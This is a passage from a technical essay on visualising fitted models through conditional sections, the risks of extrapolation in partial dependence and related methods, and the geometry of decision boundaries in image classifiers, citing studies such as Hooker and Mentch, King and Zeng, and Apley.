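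A partial dependence plot, the more common way to show the effect of two inputs, would not have shown this. It averages the model's output over the observed values of the other inputs, so it gives one picture for all seasons and years. The average also includes extrapolated outputs, such as those for summer temperatures on winter days.

The sections suggested a simpler model: a generalised additive model with a smooth joint term for temperature and humidity, an interaction between temperature and season, a smooth term for wind, and straight-line terms for everything else. The table compares its root mean squared error with that of the random forest. This error is measured in rentals and penalises large mistakes heavily.

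| Model | Error on fitted records | Error on test records |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 438.1 | 748.1 |
| Additive model | 573.1 | 670.2 |

The random forest has a lower error than the additive model on the records used for fitting, but its error rises by 71% on new ones. The additive model's error rises by only 17%, so on new records it is about 10% lower than the forest's. The additive model is also easier to explain and comes with confidence intervals.

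This is good evidence that sections can lead an analyst to a better model, though from a single example with one split of the data. Nobody tried to improve the random forest without looking at sections, so we can't tell how much of the gain another method would have achieved. The researchers also chose the important sections by hand and used the tours to compare the finished models.

The additive model's curve seemed to fit better at most of the five stops on a k-medoids tour. A lack-of-fit tour, also with five stops, showed observations that both models predicted badly, all from 2012. Since two very different models failed on the same cases, the cause may be something that happened that year and is missing from the inputs.

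In the glaucoma data, a lack-of-fit tour helped to show where a simple model, a single classification tree, was weak. The tree had misclassified 20 of the 399 patients used to fit it, while a random forest had classified them all correctly. Hurley and colleagues found that most of the tree's errors were in one small range of the two main eye measurements. The random forest's probabilities changed abruptly in the same range, which suggests that it had overfitted to individual patients and that the cases there are hard to tell apart with these data.

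### How many inputs are too many

Hurley and colleagues give a limit of about 30 inputs for condvis2. Screen size and computer speed set this limit, along with one of about 100,000 cases. Plots that show the conditioning variables singly or in pairs have room for perhaps 10 to 15 inputs. A parallel coordinates plot, which gives each variable its own vertical axis and draws each observation as a line across all of them, has room for 30. With more cases or inputs, the display responds too slowly for interactive use.

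With 30 independent, normally distributed conditioning variables and 100,000 cases, only about one in 3,000 sections taken at randomly chosen observations would show even one other case. The limit of 30 is realistic only because real inputs are usually related. An analyst whose inputs are nearly independent will run out of nearby cases with far fewer conditioning variables. Categorical inputs can also cause problems. O'Connell and colleagues found the original condvis unsuitable for those with more than four or five levels, because its plots did not show them well enough for choosing a section.

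In larger models with hidden inputs, a tour stop copied from an observation matches it on the visible conditioning variables but generally not on the hidden ones, so the tours lose one of their advantages.

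## Recognising extrapolation along a curve or surface

Fading distant observations warns an analyst of extrapolation in one section at a time. Two of the most common plots of fitted models combine many sections in one chart, usually without such a warning.

### One curve per observation, and their average

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed individual conditional expectation curves, one section for each of the N observations. The curve for observation i is

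f(x_S, x_C = x_iC)

where x_iC stands for that observation's own conditioning values. Partial dependence, an older method, is the average of these curves:

PD(x_S) = (1/N) Σ f(x_S, x_C = x_iC)

In the linear car model, the 32 curves along weight are parallel lines, and their average is the line for a car with the average horsepower, 147. When inputs interact, the average can hide what the model does. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the slope along one input was +5 for about half the cases and −5 for the rest. The fitted model's partial dependence curve was nearly flat, although the individual curves clearly rose or fell.

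Each individual curve passes through only one combination of inputs that is certain to be in the records, at the observation's own value of the section variable. The rest of the curve shows the model's output for the same observation with that value changed. In Hurley's trail data, the curve for the hottest day starts at a high of 40°F, but that day's low was 71°F. The part of the curve below 71°F is therefore impossible, because a day's high can't be lower than its low.

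Partial dependence includes these outputs in the average. Its value at 40°F is the mean of 90 predictions, one for each day in the records, and every day with a low above 40°F contributes a prediction for impossible weather. The finished curve doesn't show this. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a starker example. If a model's inputs include both gender and pregnancy, such methods would evaluate it for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

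The grid can cause extrapolation too, even when the inputs are independent. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, point out that an evenly spaced grid over an input with a few extreme values places many points in the gap between those values and the rest of the data. They recommend using quantiles or randomly chosen recorded values as the grid points instead.

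### What correlated inputs do to flexible models

Hooker and Mentch measured how far such outputs can distort an analysis. They simulated an outcome with a known formula:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5·x₇ + 0.8·x₈ + 1.2·x₉ + 1.5·x₁₀ + noise

All ten inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They were independent, except that x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. The researchers fitted three models to 2,000 such cases: a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression. They averaged the results over repeated simulations.

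They then ranked the inputs by permutation importance, which is the increase in the model's error when the software shuffles one input's values among the cases and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Shuffling moves each case to another point on its own individual conditional expectation curve, so the measure relies on the same kind of output as partial dependence.

When all ten inputs were independent, all three models gave the correct order, with x₁ to x₅ tied. With the correlation, the forest and the neural network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear regression's ranking did not change.

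Hooker and Mentch proved that the expected importance of input j in a linear regression is

2 β_j² Σ (x_ij − x̄_j)²

where β_j is its fitted coefficient and x̄_j its mean. The formula contains nothing about the other inputs, so their correlation with input j cannot affect it. It also shows that the flexible models' error was large. The correct score for x₉ is 1.2², or 1.44, times the score for x₁, yet x₁ often came out ahead.

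The linear regression extrapolates as much as the other two models, but it does so correctly here because the true relationship happens to be linear. If the relationship were curved, the regression's ranking would be just as stable, but its outputs in the empty regions could be badly wrong.

More data only partly solves the problem. In a variant with up to 5,000 cases, larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, the error shrank, but x₁ and x₂ still ranked too high.

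### How a forest fills an empty corner

To explain the result, Hooker and Mentch used a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose correlation was again 0.9. The 200 cases therefore lay in a band along the diagonal of a square, which left the top-left and bottom-right corners almost empty. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise. Because x₂ had no effect, every contour on a correct map of the output would be vertical. The forest's contours were roughly vertical inside the band but became more diagonal in the corners, as if x₂ affected the outcome.

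This happens because a decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts, for each one, the average outcome of the cases inside it. A rectangle must contain at least one case, so any rectangle that covers an empty corner also extends into the band.

At the point x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.1, the correct output is 0.9. In some trees, the rectangle around this point extends upwards to cases where both inputs are high, so the output is close to 0.9. In others, it extends left to cases where both are low, so the output is close to 0.1. A forest averages its trees, so an even split would give an output of about 0.5. Shuffling x₂ can move a case from (0.9, 0.9) to this point. The prediction would then drop from about 0.9 to about 0.5, making x₂ seem important although it has no effect on the outcome.

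This only partly explains the ten-input simulation, in which x₁ and x₂ both had real effects and were both overrated. Hooker and Mentch add that two inputs that rise and fall together give the trees a stronger joint signal, so more splits use one or the other. The extra splits reduce the flattening that forests usually show near the ends of an input's range.

A neural network's mistakes away from the data depend on the particular training run, whereas a forest tends to make the same mistake each time. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on similar two-input data, the networks' outputs varied much more in the empty corners than in the band.

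### Why the data cannot settle it

With real data, analysts do not have the true formula to compare with. O'Connell and colleagues compared two power-plant models, a support vector machine and an additive model, and found that they agreed only near the observations. Along air temperature, some bends in the support vector machine's curve occurred where there were no observations.

Two models can fit the records equally well and still differ away from the recorded inputs. Suppose a function f fits the records well, and let g be any function that equals zero at every recorded combination of inputs. Then f + g has exactly the same error on the records as f, however large g is between those combinations. Since the records can't be used to choose between f and f + g, the choice depends on the fitting procedure.

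An additive model applies the same temperature curve at every section point, so its output in an empty region relies on cases recorded under other conditions. The support vector machine that O'Connell and colleagues used relies mostly on similar cases, and its output settles to a constant far from all recorded cases. Either assumption may be reasonable, but the records contain no evidence about which holds in the empty region. Testing on held-out records doesn't help if they come from the same regions as the rest.

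King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved that the room for disagreement grows with distance from the data. They consider two models, g₁ and g₂, that give about the same output at some point X* in the middle of the data. They also assume that the models' slopes are limited, so that over any distance d the first model changes by at most L₁d and the second by at most L₂d. At another point x, each model can have moved away from the shared value by no more than its own limit, so

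|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x to X*)

Suppose two models of fuel economy agree for cars of 5,000 pounds, and neither model's prediction changes by more than 5 miles per gallon for every 1,000 pounds. Their predictions can then differ by up to 10 miles per gallon at 6,000 pounds and 20 at 7,000.

This is only an upper limit, so two models may agree even far from the data. The proof also does not cover functions that jump, such as trees and forests. But a forest's outputs are averages of recorded outcomes, so two forests fitted to the same records cannot differ by more than the range of those outcomes.

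An ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty, because it is calculated on the assumption that the model has the right form. King and Zeng give the example of a straight line and a gentle curve that are indistinguishable within the range of the data. Further out, the curve leaves the line's confidence interval, even though the interval widens with distance. They conclude that looking for a better model is then futile without better data, better theory or a different question. Theory could help with the power plant. O'Connell and colleagues note that engineers understand the underlying processes well, although modelling them requires difficult calculations.

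### Fitting several models

These results suggest checking for extrapolation by fitting several models that predict the records about equally well and drawing them all on the same section. Where the curves differ, they depend on the choice of model. This check requires no measure of distance, and it shows the size of the disagreement in the units of the outcome.

The models should be of different kinds. If an analyst refitted only the forest in the two-input example, each new forest would bend its contours in much the same way, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Fitting a linear regression or a neural network as well would reveal the problem.

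Refitting a single kind of model is still useful for finding results that are due to chance. Molnar and colleagues simulated 100 cases in which an input had no effect and fitted a random forest, whose partial dependence curve suggested an effect. When they drew new data and refitted the forest ten times, the curves varied enough to show that any one of them could mislead. An analyst can do the same with an image classifier by retraining the network from different random starting weights.

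Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. King and Zeng object that analysts usually compare only models that are convenient to fit, and these may share an assumption that is wrong in the empty region. For example, smooth models might all make the same mistake about six-year-old smokers.

### Marking the supported part of a curve

As another check, Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each individual curve at the observation's actual value of the section variable. Stretches with many curves but no dots are probably extrapolation.

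They tested this on 1,000 simulated cases with two inputs between −1 and 1, in which x₁ and x₂ were never both positive. The outcome was 10x₁², plus 1 if x₂ was at least zero, plus noise. On the curves for cases with positive x₂, all the dots lay at negative values of x₁. A random forest's curves still rose at positive values of x₁, roughly in proportion to x₁². This extrapolation may be sensible, but another algorithm could well have produced a different one.

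The dots were also informative on real data. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a neural network to tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted score fell as pH increased and then rose again. The rising part had no dots, so the researchers attributed it to extrapolation, probably driven by the upward trend among stronger wines.

Hooker and Mentch went further and drew each curve as a solid line only over the values that were plausible given the case's other inputs. They could do this because they had simulated the data and knew how the inputs were related. With real data, an analyst must estimate the plausible range for each case, and a poor estimate will mark the wrong part of the curve as safe.

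Hooker and Mentch warn that trying to repair partial dependence by averaging only the solid parts of the curves can be strongly misleading. Suppose a model's output is x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are strongly positively correlated. Every curve along x₁ is flat, because the model ignores x₁. But the solid parts on the left belong to cases with low x₂, and those on the right to cases with high x₂. Their average therefore rises from left to right, and x₁ appears to have an effect.

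### Hulls, distances and densities

King and Zeng test whether a point is close to the recorded inputs, without using the model. They had political forecasts in mind, and they call a question extreme if its answer depends more on assumptions than on data.

King and Zeng's first test uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the observations. For one input, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest value. For two it is a polygon, and for three it resembles shrink wrap around the points. They call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation.

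Listing the faces of a hull soon becomes impractical, since their number can grow like n^(k/2) for n observations and k variables. King and Zeng avoid this by testing membership directly. A point x is inside the hull if there are weights w_i, none of them negative, such that

Σ w_i = 1 and Σ w_i x_i = x

The point must be a weighted average of observations. Standard linear programming software can check whether such weights exist, and King and Zeng report that their algorithm takes seconds even with very many variables.

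For the trail data, the hull test would catch every impossible day whose high is below its low. Each recorded day has a high at least equal to its low, and the same is true of any weighted average of recorded days, so no such impossible day can be inside the hull.

The convex hull test is less reliable when the data have a dent or a hole. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the observations fill three quarters of a square. The convex hull cuts diagonally across the empty quarter and includes half of it. The point (0.4, 0.4) therefore passes the test, although no case could occur there. A few outliers can also stretch the hull over a large empty area, so King and Zeng advise removing them first.

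For this reason they add a second test, based on a form of the Gower distance that takes an average over the K inputs instead of a sum:

G² = (1/K) Σ |x_k − x_ik| / r_k

where r_k is the range of input k. A value of 0.3 means that the two points are, on average, 30% of the range apart on each input. King and Zeng suggest counting the observations that are closer to the point than the typical distance between two observations. If there are hardly any, the answer will depend heavily on the model.

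King and Zeng applied both tests to a standard question in political science, the effect of democracy, using data on countries year by year. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 were inside the hull, so the data could support questions about them. Canada as an autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy, both in 1996, were outside it. The typical distance between observations was about 0.1. About a quarter of the observations were that close to the hypothetical Hungary, and essentially none were that close to the hypothetical Saudi Arabia. King and Zeng then switched every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa, which gave 5,814 hypothetical cases. Only 28.4% were inside the hull, so most of this widely studied comparison was extrapolation.

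Because the distance test averages over inputs, it could easily miss one impossible value among 19 ordinary ones. With 20 inputs, a difference of the full range on one input adds only 0.05 to the distance, which is half the cut-off in the democracy data.

Both tests can also be too strict, because they ignore how the model behaves. King and Zeng (2009) accept in a reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, that their measures may be too conservative if the analyst's assumptions about the model are correct. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, for example, the tests would flag the empty corners for the linear regression too, even though its outputs there are accurate. King and Zeng answer that researchers are seldom certain of such assumptions and cannot test them with observational data.

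In principle, a density estimate would be better than either test because it indicates how common inputs are around any given point, so it would detect holes that the hull covers. But King and Zeng consider it difficult or infeasible to estimate the support from a sample with more than a few variables, and Hooker and Mentch expect density estimates to be inaccurate in high dimensions. With many variables, most regions contain no cases, which is also why sections run out of observations. It is then hard to tell from the records which empty regions are merely rare and which are impossible.

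### Accumulated local effects

An analyst can also try to avoid extrapolation rather than detect it. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed accumulated local effects, a replacement for partial dependence that moves each observation only a short distance.

The software first divides the section variable into intervals with about the same number of cases in each. For every case in an interval, it computes the model's output at the upper end minus the output at the lower end, using the case's own values for all the other inputs. It averages these differences within each interval and adds the averages up from left to right:

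ALE(x) = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i [f(z_k, x_iC) − f(z_(k−1), x_iC)] − constant

Here z_(k−1) and z_k are the ends of interval k, n_k is the number of cases in it, and the first sum runs over the intervals up to x. The constant centres the curve on zero. In the trail data, the hottest day would count only in the highest interval, where its high temperature might vary from 93°F to 97°F but would never drop to 40°F.

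Using differences removes the influence of correlated inputs. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂², and x₂ rises with x₁. Averaging the outputs of cases with similar x₁ would produce a curve that includes the effect of x₂². Each of Apley's differences subtracts two outputs with the same x₂, so x₂² cancels.

Apley tried this model on 200 cases close to the diagonal. A large regression tree overestimated the outcome in the empty top-left corner, which made the partial dependence curve for x₁ much too high at low values. The accumulated local effects were close to the truth. Apley then added noise to the outcome and fitted 50 neural networks to fresh samples. The accumulated local effects were accurate every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. Accumulated local effects are also faster to compute, because they need two model outputs per case instead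 of one for each grid value. With 50 grid values, that is 25 times fewer outputs.

The curve contains no information about empty regions, so an analyst who plans to use the model there gets no warning from it. Hurley also notes that the curve shows only an average and hides any differences between individual cases.

Interactions can also produce a curve that is hard to interpret. Apley considers the model f = x₁x₂, where both inputs follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. The slope along x₁ is x₂, and cases with x₁ = z have an average x₂ of ρz. Adding up these slopes and centring the result gives

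ALE(x₁) = ½ρ(x₁² − 1)

which Apley prints without the factor of one half. For a positive correlation this is a U-shaped curve, while partial dependence is zero everywhere. Yet every section of this model along x₁ is a straight line with slope x₂, so neither summary looks like a typical section. Apley's own advice is not to interpret the curve for a single input in isolation when there are strong interactions, but to look at the two inputs together.

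### Describing the model or the world

Not everyone regards extrapolation as a flaw. Molnar and colleagues describe partial dependence and similar methods as true to the model but not to the data. An analyst who wants to know how a model reacts to inputs outside the data must supply them. On this view, the forest's curves in the two-input example are correct because the forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, though they would be wrong as a description of how the outcome depends on x₂.

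Methods that stay within the data have the opposite problem. Molnar and colleagues point out that averaging the model's output over cases with similar x₁ can produce a curve that shows an effect for an input the model never uses. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that when inputs are highly correlated, importance measures that ignore the relationships between them often give drastically different results from measures that account for them, and that both kinds have serious shortcomings.

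Using records of hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature seemed important when they shuffled it and kept the same random forest, but quite unimportant when they fitted a new forest after shuffling. The first result measures how much that particular forest relies on temperature, while the second measures how much accuracy a forest loses when fitted without it, which may be little if other inputs carry the same information.

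The reply is sound as long as the analyst's question is about the model. It matters most when somebody may later give the model unusual inputs, because the model's outputs will then have consequences even if they are inaccurate. The reply doesn't justify using partial dependence to draw conclusions about lungs or trail use. Even for questions about the model, a single section at a known point is easier to interpret than an average over realistic and impossible cases.

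If a set of curves is meant to describe a model, we should be able to predict the model's outputs from them. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) test this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. For a new case, they read off the height of each input's curve, add the heights and a constant, and compare the total with the model's output. The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a method no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

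The researchers ran the test on 13 real datasets with four kinds of model. Partial dependence scored 0.70 and accumulated local effects 0.71, a difference that could be due to chance. LIME scored 0.54. SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs, scored highest at 0.80 after the researchers smoothed its results into curves. When they shuffled the values along each curve, all the scores fell below zero, so the test responds to the curves' shapes.

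Accumulated local effects did no better than partial dependence, which is surprising because Apley designed them for correlated inputs, and inputs in real datasets are usually correlated. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the method gains from avoiding extrapolation but loses about as much from interactions, though they did not test this. Their score also uses only real held-out cases, so it measures how well the curves describe the model where there are data. A curve could score well and still be misleading about an empty region.

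The researchers also proved that if the inputs are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best summary of the model as a sum of one-input curves, so rescaling the curves can't improve it. If rescaling does help on new cases, the inputs are probably related, and partial dependence may rest on unrealistic combinations of inputs. To check this, they simulated datasets with eight inputs. The table gives the results when every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.85.

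| Model | R² with the curves as drawn | R² after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.885 | 0.947 |
| Random forest | 0.905 | 0.940 |
| Neural network | 0.541 | 0.813 |
| Support vector machine | 0.623 | 0.798 |

Gradient boosting and random forests combine many trees, and their outputs away from the data stay within the range they learned from it. Neural networks and support vector machines are smooth functions whose outputs can go much higher or lower there. Selbæk and Hammer think this is why the last two gained so much more from rescaling, but they did not compare outputs near the data with outputs away from it.

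Rescaling takes only one extra regression once the curves are drawn, so it is an easy way to get a warning of extrapolation. It does not show which parts of a curve are extrapolation, and a gain of the same size can mean different things for different models. The gain should be zero when the inputs are independent. It was close to zero for three of the four models, but for random forests rescaling lowered the score by 1.5% to 4.1%.

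## Sections through the inputs of image classifiers

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and returns a class, such as "frog" or "ship". Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier has 3,072 inputs, about a hundred times the limit for condvis2. A tester can still compute a section, because the network returns a class for any 3,072 numbers, but it is difficult to choose the section's direction.

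### Why one pixel tells little

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far photographs are from the class boundary, the surface where a network's predicted class changes. Distances here are Euclidean, taken over all 3,072 colour values of an image, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. In a network with ordinary training, 46 of 100 test photographs were within 0.1 of the boundary. A change of 0.1, spread evenly, alters each value by about half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

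A section along one pixel value would usually miss this boundary. If the boundary is flat near the photograph and the shortest route to it changes all 3,072 values equally, changing a single value by one unit brings the image only 1/√3072, or about 1/55, of a unit closer. Reaching a boundary 0.1 away would mean changing that value by about 5.5, but it can change by at most 1, so all 3,072 such sections would show the same class from end to end.

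The tester therefore has to choose directions that change many values at once. Starting from an image x₀, with two perpendicular directions v and w, the section is the graph of

f(x₀ + a·v + b·w)

against a and b. This is the earlier definition with the axes turned, as in the slice tour. The section variables are a and b, and the conditioning variables are the image's positions along the other 3,070 perpendicular directions.

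### Random directions

Moving in a random direction approaches the boundary about as slowly as changing a single pixel value, but it can go further before pixel values leave their valid range because the change is spread over the whole image. After 5.5 units, each value has changed by about 0.1, which looks like grain. Such a section mainly shows how the classifier responds to noise.

If the starting image is also random, a section may show little variation. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took planes through images of random pixel values and through photographs with shuffled pixels. The predicted class was almost uniform across these planes. A DenseNet classified all the random-pixel images as birds, while a vision transformer (ViT) classified them as frogs or automobiles.

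Somepalli and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently smooth network must behave like this. Suppose that changing every pixel value by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.1 × L, and likewise for other distances. For an image of n random pixel values, the output is then within t of its median over all possible images with a probability of at least

1 − L·e^(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

With n = 3,072, L = 5 and t = 0.1, this probability is above 99.9%. But ordinary classifiers are much less smooth. If the probability a network gives to the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over a distance of 0.1, then L is at least 222. The formula then gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Uniform planes do occur, but this proof doesn't explain them for networks as sensitive as the one Paiton and colleagues measured.

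Larger random sections do meet other classes. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) describes cutting the 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 input space with random flat sections of various dimensions. Sections with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions were enough to meet regions where the network gave a single class a probability above 50%. In a room, a line will generally hit a wall but miss another line, because two flat objects usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least three. By the same reasoning, a class region that a small section can meet must have close to 3,072 dimensions. Estimates of the dimension of the set of photographs are small, so nearly all of each class region consists of images unlike any photograph.

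### Lines and planes through real images

To stay closer to the data, a tester can draw a line between two photographs x₁ and x₂:

(1 − α)x₁ + αx₂

The images on a straight line between two real images resemble double exposures, except at the ends (α = 0 and α = 1), where they are the real images. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, used such lines to study a network that distinguished ships from planes using 200 numbers summarising each image instead of its pixels. Most lines crossed the class boundary only once. Of the lines between two correctly classified test ships, 89% stayed entirely in the "ship" class, and chains of such lines connected every pair of ships.

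Somepalli and colleagues extended this to planes through three photographs. The first axis runs from one photograph to another. The second is the part of the direction to the third photograph that is perpendicular to the first. As expected from the slice formula, the plane normally contains no other photographs. Each point inside the triangle formed by the three photographs is a weighted average of them.

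The researchers compared several fitted models, as the previous section recommends. They trained networks of the same design from different random starting weights, then compared their predicted classes at 2,500 points on each of 500 of these planes. The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022) compares agreement on the planes with agreement on test photographs, including some that the researchers had cropped, rotated, blurred or recoloured.

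| Network | Test photographs | Altered photographs | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| ViT | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Two ResNet-18 networks disagree on 4% of test photographs but on 16% of points in the planes, so agreement on ordinary test data overstates how much the networks have in common. Agreement falls by almost the same amount on the altered photographs, and the four designs rank in the same order. The altered photographs are also much more realistic than blends of three pictures, so they are probably the better test for measuring stability alone.

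The planes show differences between networks that a score does not. On one plane, ViT and MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that convolutional networks such as ResNet did not. In another experiment, the researchers gave 20% of the training photographs wrong labels and varied the width of a ResNet-18. When the network was just wide enough to fit its training data, the planes broke up into many small regions that changed with retraining. At the standard width, which is more than six times as large, the regions were smooth again and much more reproducible.

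Small regions that are separate on a plane may be connected outside it. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, using larger photographs and six networks, some of them newer designs. For each network, they took 1,000 sets of four images with the same predicted class and joined each set into a loop that stayed in that class. They then stretched a simple surface across each loop. Depending on the network, only 6.5% to 41.5% of these first surfaces stayed in the class at every point checked.

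When a surface failed, the software divided it into smaller patches and moved any new corner with the wrong class back into the right one. The software filled all 6,000 loops this way, so a hole in a class on a simple surface is weak evidence of a hole in the whole class region. The software checked only sample points, so it could have missed very small holes. It also allowed images that looked unnatural or had pixel values outside the valid range.

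### Directions in which the class changes soonest

Lines and planes between photographs cover long distances. If a typical colour value differs by 0.3 between two photographs, they are 17 units apart, but the nearest class boundary may be only 0.1 units away. A tester has to search for that boundary to see it, as attackers do to find small changes that fool a classifier.

One way to find a nearby boundary with little computation is to move from the photograph in the direction in which the output changes fastest there. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that the boundary in that direction was on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest boundary point they could find. But for 7% of the data, the path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary. Estimates of the distance from the slope alone, without following the path, were much less accurate and could be too low by a factor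 of 20 or more.

Paiton and colleagues looked for many such directions around each photograph. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, ten from each class, which all the networks under study had classified correctly. For each photograph, an optimisation program searched for the smallest valid change that would alter the predicted class, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then one at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 changes. The program may not have found the smallest change each time, so the true distances may be shorter.

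The researchers compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to fool it. The table shows how many of the 100 photographs changed class within a given distance, calculated from the accuracies reported for their two ResNet-50 networks.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
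|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, 89 photographs changed class within a distance of 0.25 even in the tenth direction. Spread evenly over the photograph, that distance changes each colour value by about one step on the scale of 0 to 255. A single flat boundary could not produce this result, because any direction at right angles to the shortest route would run parallel to the boundary. The boundary must therefore curve around the photograph, or several boundaries must lie close to it.

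The distance grew mostly over the first few directions, then continued to grow slowly up to the fiftieth. The changes became visible at around the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

The researchers also checked the space between these directions by drawing 100 random mixtures of them for each photograph and number of directions, and searching for the boundary along each mixture. The distance to the boundary usually varied smoothly, but occasionally it was much greater between two directions than along either. They conclude that the images that fool a network fill large continuous regions close to real photographs, and are not isolated points.

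Many of the random mixtures left the range of possible pixel values before they met a boundary, so Paiton and colleagues reported distances only for boundary points inside the range. These covered at least 40% of the mixtures for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. The missing boundary points are probably further away than the others, in which case the averages make the boundary look closer than it is. The problem was worse for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixel values are mostly near the ends of the range. With mixtures of six directions, the ordinary network's boundary was outside the range 90% of the time.

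Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. It also made the neighbouring classes more varied for eight of the ten classes, but for only six in a larger network. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

A tester who used only random directions might have underestimated this influence. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curved less in random sections than in sections along the directions they had searched for, and that the two training methods looked more alike in the random sections. However, the searched directions show the classifier at its most fragile and do not show how often such changes occur in practice.

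### Boundaries where there are no data

Boundaries can form where the training data contain no information. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, showed this with an example simple enough to draw. One class is a circle of radius 1 and the other a circle of radius 3 around the same centre, each with 1,000 training points. Both circles lie flat in three-dimensional space at height z = 0. The researchers trained a small network to tell the circles apart, then took horizontal sections at heights from −5 to 5.

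Only the section at z = 0 contains data, but the class boundary continues into the other sections. The researchers drew the boundary for several training algorithms and lengths of training. They averaged each picture over 20 retrained networks, so faded colours show where the networks disagreed.

The training data do not determine how the boundary depends on height. At each training step, the adjustment to a weight that multiplies z is proportional to z, which is zero for every training point. Unless the algorithm also shrinks all weights at each step, these weights keep their random starting values. The sections above and below the data therefore depend partly on chance.

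A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the class of the closest training point, behaves more predictably. At height z and distance r from the central axis, the squared distances to the two circles are

(r − 1)² + z² and (r − 3)² + z²

The z² terms cancel, so the distances are equal at r = 2 at every height. With densely sampled circles, every section would show almost the same boundary, a circle of radius 2. This is also an assumption about the empty region, but it keeps the boundary as far as possible from both classes.

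When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added more unused dimensions, the network became steadily easier to fool, although the circles were no closer together. With ten or more unused dimensions, over 90% of an attack algorithm's changes were within 10° of perpendicular to the circles. The nearest-neighbour classifier almost always classified the same altered points correctly.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021), the training data again lay in a plane inside a three-dimensional space, this time with clusters of two classes arranged like a chessboard. The boundary stayed close to the plane, passing just below the clusters of one class and just above those of the other, rather than rising from the plane as walls between the clusters. A section a little above the plane would therefore show one class everywhere, and a section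 a little below it would show the other.

Shamir and colleagues believe that the same thing happens with photographs, which lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A tiny step off the surface would then be enough to change the predicted class. They expect adversarial training to push the decision boundary further from the surface, and later measurements by Paiton and colleagues agree with this. The evidence for this explanation is less direct than in the three-dimensional example because nobody can draw the surface of real photographs exactly.

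### Are new photographs extrapolation?

King and Zeng's convex-hull test gives strange results for images. Every point in the triangle between three training photographs, say of a frog, a bird and an aeroplane, counts as interpolation, even though no camera would produce such a blend. A new photograph of a frog will almost certainly count as extrapolation.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that new inputs almost never lie inside the convex hull of the training set when the inputs have more than about 100 dimensions. For example, if each input has d independent, normally distributed coordinates, a new input is typically √d standard deviations from the centre. It can lie inside the hull only if at least one training input is at least that far out in the same direction. About one training input in 260,000 is that far out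 when d is 20 (4.5 standard deviations), and about one in 10^23 when d is 100 (ten standard deviations).

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in images, whose pixel values are not independent. In several collections, including CIFAR, the share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero as they included more pixels. Even when they described each image by only 30 features that a network had learned, new images rarely fell inside the hull.

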